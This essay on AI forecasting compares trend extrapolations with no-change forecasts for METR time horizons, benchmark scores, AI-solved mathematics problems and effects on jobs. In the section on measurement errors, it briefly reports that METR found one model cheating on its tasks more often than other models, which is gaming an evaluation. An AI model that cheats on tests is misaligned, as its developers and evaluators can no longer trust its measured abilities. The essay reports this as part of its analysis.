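### The March 2025 trend and later results

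METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. METR now estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, released in February 2025. The table projects that figure forward, doubling it every 196 days, and compares the projection with two later results.

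| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Trend forecast | 3.4 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Result | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The February result is for Claude Opus 4.6. The September result, for GPT-6 Astra, is much rougher and comes from METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used a set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that puts this result at about a human working week.

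The trend forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 in February and about 5.6 in September, while the no-change forecast was too low by factors of 12 and 40. The trend captured about half of the growth measured in doublings, but much less measured in hours. In February it missed by 8.6 hours, compared with 11 for the no-change forecast.

The plain trend also predicted progress better than one argument for a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. On that view, time horizons might have reached eight hours by August. METR measured 2.3 hours for GPT-5 that month, which is closer to the 1.7 hours obtained by extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original estimate.

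### How the starting year changes the forecast

When METR revised its tasks in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons depended heavily on which years it included. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and applies METR's three doubling times.

| Data used | Doubling time | February 2026 | September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
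| Latest value only (no change) | – | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 24 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 48 hours | 122 hours |

All three trends were below the 12 hours measured in February, though METR's 95% interval for that result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The September result of about 40 hours lies between the two faster trends. By the end of the year, the highest trend forecast is more than five times the lowest, so predicting that "the trend continues" gives very different forecasts depending on which trend is used.

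A trend line fitted to recent data shows a change of pace sooner, but it rests on few models. For its revised task set, METR re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of which had been the best of their time. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the revised one. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

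### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from the models' scores on those benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index isn't tied to an outside measure such as human working time. The index can therefore cover more subjects, but a ten-point rise is harder to interpret.

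*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, reports that progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Someone who extended the old rate at that point would have predicted half of the later rise, while a no-change forecast would have predicted none of it. The trend forecast's absolute error would have been half as large as the no-change forecast's, and its squared error a quarter as large.

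For no change to win, progress on the index would have had to fall below half its earlier rate. Instead it doubled.

The index is a useful check because METR's tasks are mostly about software, which AI companies have focused on. But it scores many of the same models, so the two measures are not independent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons themselves were very different.

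Nguyen and Fithian also estimated ability directly from METR's data, without converting the estimates into hours. After rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. The steady rise therefore doesn't depend on accepting that a model can do a given number of hours of human work.

### Two benchmarks that rose from near zero

A no-change forecast can fail within months on a new benchmark. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so a no-change forecast would have been off by 39 percentage points after just over a year. Anthropic's table listed the next-best models at about 21%, so roughly half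 the rise came with a single release.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster, from 0.26% at its launch in March 2026 to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up in November. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%.

Neither benchmark had past scores at launch, so a trend forecast would have had to use a rate of improvement from older benchmarks.

These examples show how quickly no-change forecasts can fail, but not how often. Designers usually want tasks that current systems fail and later ones might solve, and people pay more attention to benchmarks whose scores are changing. This is the same selection problem as studying only technologies whose costs fell.

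### Extending a percentage score

Straight lines and repeated doubling both eventually take a percentage past 100%. The usual alternative is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens near 100%.

An S-shaped trend line assumes that the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, multiply by the same factor each year. If a score rises from 10% to 25% in a year, the odds triple from 1:9 to 1:3. If they keep tripling every year, the next three scores are 50%, 75% and 90%. Adding 15 points a year instead gives 40%, 55% and 70%, while multiplying the score by 2.5 each year gives 62.5% and then an impossible 156%.

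METR's formula gives a reason to expect this shape. If a model's time horizon is h, its odds of success on a task of length t are (h ÷ t)^β, so each doubling of h multiplies the odds by 2^β, or about 1.5 if β is 0.6. Steady exponential growth in time horizons therefore produces S-shaped growth in the success rate on tasks of any one length. Scores rise more gradually on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

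We can test the methods on ARC-AGI-3 by extending the rise from 0.26% in March to GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July.

| Method | Early September | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| No change since July | 8% | 8% |
| Straight line | 12% | 17% |
| Constant percentage growth | 45% | 486% |
| S-shaped curve | 34% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.7% | 70.3% |

The S-shaped curve was too low in September and too high in November, but both times it was much closer than a no-change forecast or a straight line. Constant percentage growth gave the best forecast in September but an absurd one in November.

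This comparison is an illustration, not a fair test, because it uses only two starting scores, from a list that mixes test set-ups. S-shaped forecasts are also very sensitive to scores near zero. If March's score had been 0.5% instead of 0.26%, the November forecast would have been 72% instead of 85%.

When scores approach the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and stops measuring progress. Two models that score 97% and 98% may differ by only a couple of tasks, or by luck, even if one is much more capable. A no-change forecast then becomes very accurate, but only because the score can barely rise. Researchers usually respond by building a harder benchmark on which scores start near zero, and the no-change forecast is likely to fail again.

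### Errors in the longest time horizons

METR's task set has the same problem. It contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 had not fully solved six of the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on five of them, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.2. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the difference reflects the small number of tasks.

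METR's analysis also covers other choices that affect the 50% time horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

A model's estimated time horizon can also fall when it succeeds at more tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

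Applying the full reductions of 35% for the curve, 30% for errors in task lengths and 40% for leaving out public tasks cuts 12 hours to about 3.3, almost exactly what the March 2025 trend implied. The corrections probably overlap, so this is likely to be too severe. But we can be less sure that growth was faster than the seven-month trend than that there was growth at all, since no change would have meant a result near one hour.

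Growth rates are more reliable than levels because an error that affects all models equally cancels out. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every time horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with uncertain task lengths. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One untested bias could change the doubling time. If METR's stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular.

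Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWEEK (2026). Even the lower figure is about twice what the March 2025 trend gives for June 2026, but the range is too wide to tell which faster trend fits best.

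### Benchmarks and ordinary work

A trend can predict benchmark scores well and still be a poor guide to everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on the quality of the whole result.

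Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a trend extrapolation with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam extrapolated the Epoch index to get an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

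Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 80% figure in May was 3.1 hours, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Staff may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Four months is a short period for judging growth. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real paid projects, also rose quickly. Still, Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 40-hour time horizon can replace a worker for a week.

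### Reasons to expect slower or faster growth

METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that keeps accelerating. METR also considered an S-shaped curve for the time horizon itself. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. A good exponential fit so far is therefore weak evidence about when growth will slow.

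The main argument for a slowdown is that computing power will limit progress. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power, which has increased three- to fourfold a year. Continuing to expand that total after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

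The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Faisal. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

The argument for faster growth is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. METR examined this with access to internal information in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. If so, extending the earlier rate would predict between a third and three-quarters of the current progress.

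METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the acceleration AI itself caused.

A small change in pace has little effect at first but a huge one later. The table starts with a doubling time of four months and shows how many times longer the time horizon becomes if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the same time, or 10% less time.

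| Each new doubling takes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 7 times | 30 times | 106 times |
| The same time | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 10% less time | 10 times | 415 times | 3.8 million times |

The accelerating path would reach an infinite time horizon after 40 months, so it can't continue that long. After one year, the three paths differ by less than METR's measurement error, which is often a factor of two in either direction. A forecaster could therefore make accurate forecasts for a year and still not know which path AI is on.

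## Open mathematics problems as a test of base rates

Mathematicians have kept track of famous unsolved problems for centuries, so a forecaster can calculate how often someone solves one. That base rate fitted the record well until 2025. In autumn 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved such problems at many times that rate, and almost every published forecast had predicted slower progress.

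### The historical rate

The best-known estimate comes from Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 page by the research group AI Impacts. The group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians posed and settled each one, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated what share remains open after a given number of years, using a method that also counts the problems nobody has settled. The share halves about every 117 years. A steady halving means that the yearly chance of a solution is constant:

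1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.59%

On this estimate, a problem that has been open for 150 years is as likely to fall next year as one posed last week.

| | 1 year | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone solves one given problem | 0.6% | 6% | 14% |
| Chance that someone solves at least one of six | 3.5% | 30% | 59% |
| Expected solutions from a list of 500 | 3 | 29 | 69 |

The middle row applies to the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The historical rate implies 0.96 solutions over that period, almost exactly the actual number. Counting only the Millennium Problems gives a similar rate, 0.65% a year.

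Bergal warns of biases that work in opposite directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated rate too high. But especially hard problems tend to become famous, which would make the estimate too low for ordinary problems.

### What people forecast

Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a Millennium-type problem until about 2054. At the historical rate, there was an even chance that somebody would solve one of the six remaining Millennium problems by 2044.

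The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Problem or substantially help to solve one. The table compares the median answers of 277 experts, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), with the historical chance that anyone would solve one, with or without AI. The historical chance is calculated for periods starting at the time of the survey, August and September 2025.

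| By the end of | Experts: AI solves one or helps substantially | Historical rate: anyone solves one |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% |
| 2030 | 20% | 17% |
| 2040 | 60% | 42% |

Until 2030 the two columns are nearly the same, so the typical expert expected AI to speed up progress very little before then. But experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Many with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI had changed the situation fundamentally. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

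Some low forecasts depended on the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that these rules almost ruled out a "yes" by 2027. He gave a probability of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

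In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the odds favour Litt if the chance of AI succeeding is below 25%. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt had expected AI to do high-quality research "probably in the next couple of decades".

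The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous Millennium Problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in 2035 just before the proof appeared, after expecting one in the 2040s in July. Some of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while, so the true expectation may have been a little earlier than 2035. Extrapolating the historical rate gives a median of about 2143, so the forecasters were already much closer to the actual date than to the base-rate estimate.

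Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Anthropic's Claude, which gave a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days, close to the historical rate of 0.06% for one problem over that period. The forecast would be sensible for a random 40-day period, but people tend to ask such a question when they have heard that something may have happened. Claude later identified this as its biggest mistake.

### The results of autumn 2026

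| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid |
| 6 October | OpenAI: full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems |
| 26 October | OpenAI: quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically (half of a Millennium Problem) |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude: the Riemann hypothesis |
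| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately: VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem |

Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks on the proof's 175,187 files and found no errors. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared on the same day. Complexity theorists had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

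The Taiwanese news report *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) lists three Millennium Problems that were still open at the end of November: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. The mass gap, the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, was also open. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had announced a proof that fluids can break down without an outside force, but had not yet released its main computer calculation.

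*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved. The results covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. If 63% of those 90 were also fully solved, mathematicians would have needed about 20 years to solve the same number, about 57, at the historical rate.

How the forecasts for 2027 score depends on what counts as solving a problem. If a proof is enough, the experts' 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, Mayland's 2% scores 0.96 and "always no" scores 1. If the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution, no solution from autumn 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027. "Always no" then scores a perfect 0, Mayland 0.0004 and the experts 0.01. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), Clay called the Riemann announcement historic but defended its unhurried evaluation. A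 no-change forecast could therefore score best under the prize rules, even though AI had done what the question was meant to detect.

### Why the base rate failed

A bad estimate of the historical rate is unlikely to explain this. At 0.59% per problem per year, the chance that people would solve two or more of six problems in one year is about 1 in 1,900. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance would still be only about 1 in 500.

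The rate accurately described the past, when people worked on these problems without capable AI. A problem's yearly chance of being solved depends on the number of serious attempts and each attempt's chance of success. Few people have the training to attempt a famous problem, and a single attempt can take years. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Once attempts became that cheap and some of them worked, the old cases were no longer a suitable reference class.

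People contributed to the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so "problems attacked by AI alone" would also be the wrong reference class. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof built on an approach by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge chose the direction that led to the Riemann proof, and Claude then did most of the final work. Human progress may have raised the chance of a Navier–Stokes solution above the historical rate, but it cannot explain why hundreds of problems in most areas of mathematics were solved within weeks.

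A forecaster could have used the base rate and still allowed for such a change. Suppose that in January 2026 someone gave a 90% chance that the historical rate still applied, and a 10% chance that AI had raised it to 20% a year for each problem. These figures are invented. The chance of at least one solution from the six problems during the year is then

0.9 × 3.5% + 0.1 × 74% = 10.5%

About 7 of the forecast's 10.5 points come from the possibility that the rate has changed. Doubling the chance of a change would add 7 points, while doubling the historical rate would add only 3, so the experts who argued about 25 years of prize history were refining the less important number.

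Under the same model, if exactly one of the six problems is solved during the year, the probability that the rate has changed rises from 10% to 56%. If two are solved, it rises to 98%. A forecaster who waited for a long new record before abandoning the old base rate would have reacted much too late.

### Signs before the proofs

In autumn 2025, people began using language models on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American reported that the models mostly served as an advanced literature search, but in at least two cases a model constructed an original proof with little human input. In early 2026, AI models solved over half of the problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Litt's reaction that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

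Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, a few days after OpenAI published ten new results. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but Litt expected one very soon. Litt said the bet went wrong because the models acquired missing abilities more easily than expected, and because their superhuman strengths, such as how much they knew, made up for abilities they still lacked. Litt had also assumed that an AI capable of writing one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work still covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

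Many public forecasts barely responded to the signs. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium Problem and have the proof published in a journal. In January 2025, its median answer was December 2033. By June 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress, the median had moved two years in the wrong direction, to December 2035, though the samples were tiny, with 14 and then 17 forecasters.

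Some people expected a solution soon. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving a Millennium Problem, perhaps within 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced the solution about 20 months after his statement. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on the 40% forecast for 2030, while most panellists with low forecasts didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a July 2025 prediction of this kind of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

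The sceptics had some evidence on their side. The median forecaster on the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, gave a 1% chance that AI would do so before July 2025, and it did not. Even in August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. But the article was about a new result on prime numbers that Claude had found after Anthropic asked it to work on the hypothesis. Although the attempt failed, it showed, about three months before the proof, that a company was trying and that the model could produce new mathematics in the area.

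### One field with checkable answers

A defender of base rates could reply that mathematics is a single field, that its answers are unusually easy to check, and that people cite it only because AI succeeded there.

The problems were chosen before the results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical computer scientists named the Millennium Problems as the point at which they would start to worry about AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign more often than any other problem. The survey, panel and Metaculus questions also came before the results.

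The choice of mathematics is more open to this criticism. The panel's survey also asked about AI's share of new drug sales, electricity use and scientific publications, and the earliest of those deadlines is in 2027. The base rate for famous problems failed early enough to attract attention, but nobody can score the forecasts for the other questions yet. The hundreds of solved problems also count as roughly one failure of a base rate, because they all have the same cause.

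Whether the result applies to other fields depends most on how easily answers can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof within hours, so companies can train AI systems on mathematics and run thousands of attempts. A new drug has to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. Similar failures are therefore most likely in other fields where tests are quick and automatic. Yudkowsky argues that AI research is one of them.

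Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the pace of autumn 2026 will continue. AI may have already solved the problems that suited it best, and OpenAI's model did not fully solve about 94% of the problems it tried. In one week in November, a betting market's odds that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction, but he also thinks the market's odds for 2029 and later are still too low.

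## Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, the economy and daily life

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and the economy have a very different record from forecasts of its abilities. Several prominent predictions of rapid change did not come true by their deadlines. Up to late 2026, a no-change forecast would have been close for most measures of employment, but badly wrong about how many people use AI at work and how much AI companies earn.

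### Predictions whose deadlines have passed

Failed predictions are easy to find, so a fair test needs a rule for choosing which predictions to include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions by stated criteria. By early September, it had final grades for five of its 11 entries. The table includes all three that are about work rather than AI's abilities. It also includes a promise by Ford, one of the driverless-car predictions by car executives that the roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

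| Prediction | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | More radiologists | About 10% more in 2026 than in 2016 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford had none | A rival, Waymo, served 14 cities by September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
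| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Missed | Too vague to date |

None of these predictions had come true by its first deadline. But the Ledger's editors look for the loudest predictions, which tend to be bold, so these misses don't show how often forecasts of rapid change fail in general.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, points out that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, combined a prediction about a task with advice about a profession. The prediction about the task was partly right but early. In 2017 an AI model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a tool's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, and that most models detect only one condition.

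The implied prediction about jobs has so far been wrong, not just early, because the number of radiologists rose. A no-change forecast beat any forecast of a fall, though a forecast of steady growth would have beaten both. The New Republic quotes Hinton as adding, "It might be 10 years", but radiologists were still in short supply in 2026. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

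Driverless taxis arrived, but mostly later than promised and in a different form. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains that "self-driving" originally meant any car, including a family's own, that needed no driver, either on board or remote. It now usually means a taxi service. Waymo opened a small one near Phoenix in 2020, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Forecasts of widespread service by 2021 were therefore about five years early. Cruise, the first American leader, closed in December 2024. General Motors had suspended Cruise's service a year earlier, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

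In January 2018, Brooks made his own forecasts with dates attached, and he thinks many readers found them very pessimistic at the time. Eight years later, he judged that they had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also predicted too early a date. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by the news site Infobae, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his prediction came true at most a year late, and possibly less, because the company may have passed 90% before September. If he meant all code, the delay is longer, since few other companies use AI as heavily.

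### Employment

Companies have overestimated how soon AI would reduce their staff. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compare two yearly surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the second, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

Even if every company that shrank had expected to, 18% of companies would have been wrong. Predicting "no reduction" for every company would have been wrong for only 14%. This comparison is rough because the two surveys may not have covered the same companies.

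The largest change that might be due to AI is a shortfall in white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to companies not hiring rather than to layoffs.

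It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. The report's researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The 1.5 million figure is the difference between a trend forecast and the actual number, and anything that broke the trend could have produced it. A no-change forecast made in April 2023 would have been only about 2% too high, closer than any forecast of growth.

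Two studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI disagree about what has happened. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of experienced workers was stable, and pay changed much less than employment.

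Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment company Apollo, found almost the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure to AI from records of how people use Claude. They detected no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023.

Age could explain part of the disagreement. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of an occupation, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce the occupation's total by only 1.3%, which would be easy to miss. But that would not explain why the studies also disagree about pay.

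In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. At a steady rate, that would mean losing 13% of those jobs a year, or about 19% in total by November 2026. The change so far appears much smaller. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Postings don't directly measure employment, though, and the prediction could still come true by 2030 if the decline accelerates.

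### Productivity and output

Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Even a very fast-growing AI industry would barely show up in national figures at this stage. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $100 billion in July 2026, about 0.3% of annual US output of just over $30 trillion. Some of that revenue comes from abroad. Much of the rest comes from businesses, whose spending on AI raises total output only if it helps them produce more.

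Gains in productivity, or output per hour worked, would also be hard to see. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If these tasks take an average amount of time and AI cuts that time by a quarter, total working time would fall by 1.4%. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

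Official statistics can also be slow to record new kinds of jobs. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that jobs created by new technologies can be hard to capture in standard labour data. Lost jobs could therefore be easier to count than new ones.

### Use and revenue

The no-change forecast for AI use was soon wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Rike and Buchanan report that in August 2026 the accounting firm PwC found that 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it often. Counting users therefore exaggerates how much work AI does. Even so, forecasters expected AI to assist with only 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the actual share was 5.7%.

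Revenue also rose faster than the AI Digest respondents had forecast, while public concern rose more slowly. Epoch AI's analyst, reviewing the survey, quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that AI models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it to take a long time. The analyst thought the survey largely supported this, but saw revenue as a possible exception because customers increased their spending faster than either group's view would suggest.

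### Why effects can lag behind capabilities

Companies often have to do much more than buy AI before they can use it. Most radiology models do one task on one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Hospitals also have to check each tool on their own patients and equipment, because a tool that worked elsewhere may not work as well there.

Rules can prevent AI from reading scans without a doctor. Mousa reports that the US Food and Drug Administration sets a much higher standard for software that works alone, and that developers need new approval if they retrain a model. Some malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The data company MedScout found that payment determines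 which imaging tools spread, and that hospitals buy AI to handle more scans rather than to replace radiologists, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

Most jobs also combine several tasks. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time and nothing else changed, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time. A 22% increase in scans would then keep the same number of radiologists busy, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI did all the interpreting, scans would have to increase by 56%. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their time reading scans, so AI could replace more of their work.

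Faster work can increase demand for it too. As American hospitals replaced film with digital images, scans per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa found no record of hospitals laying off radiologists because of the change.

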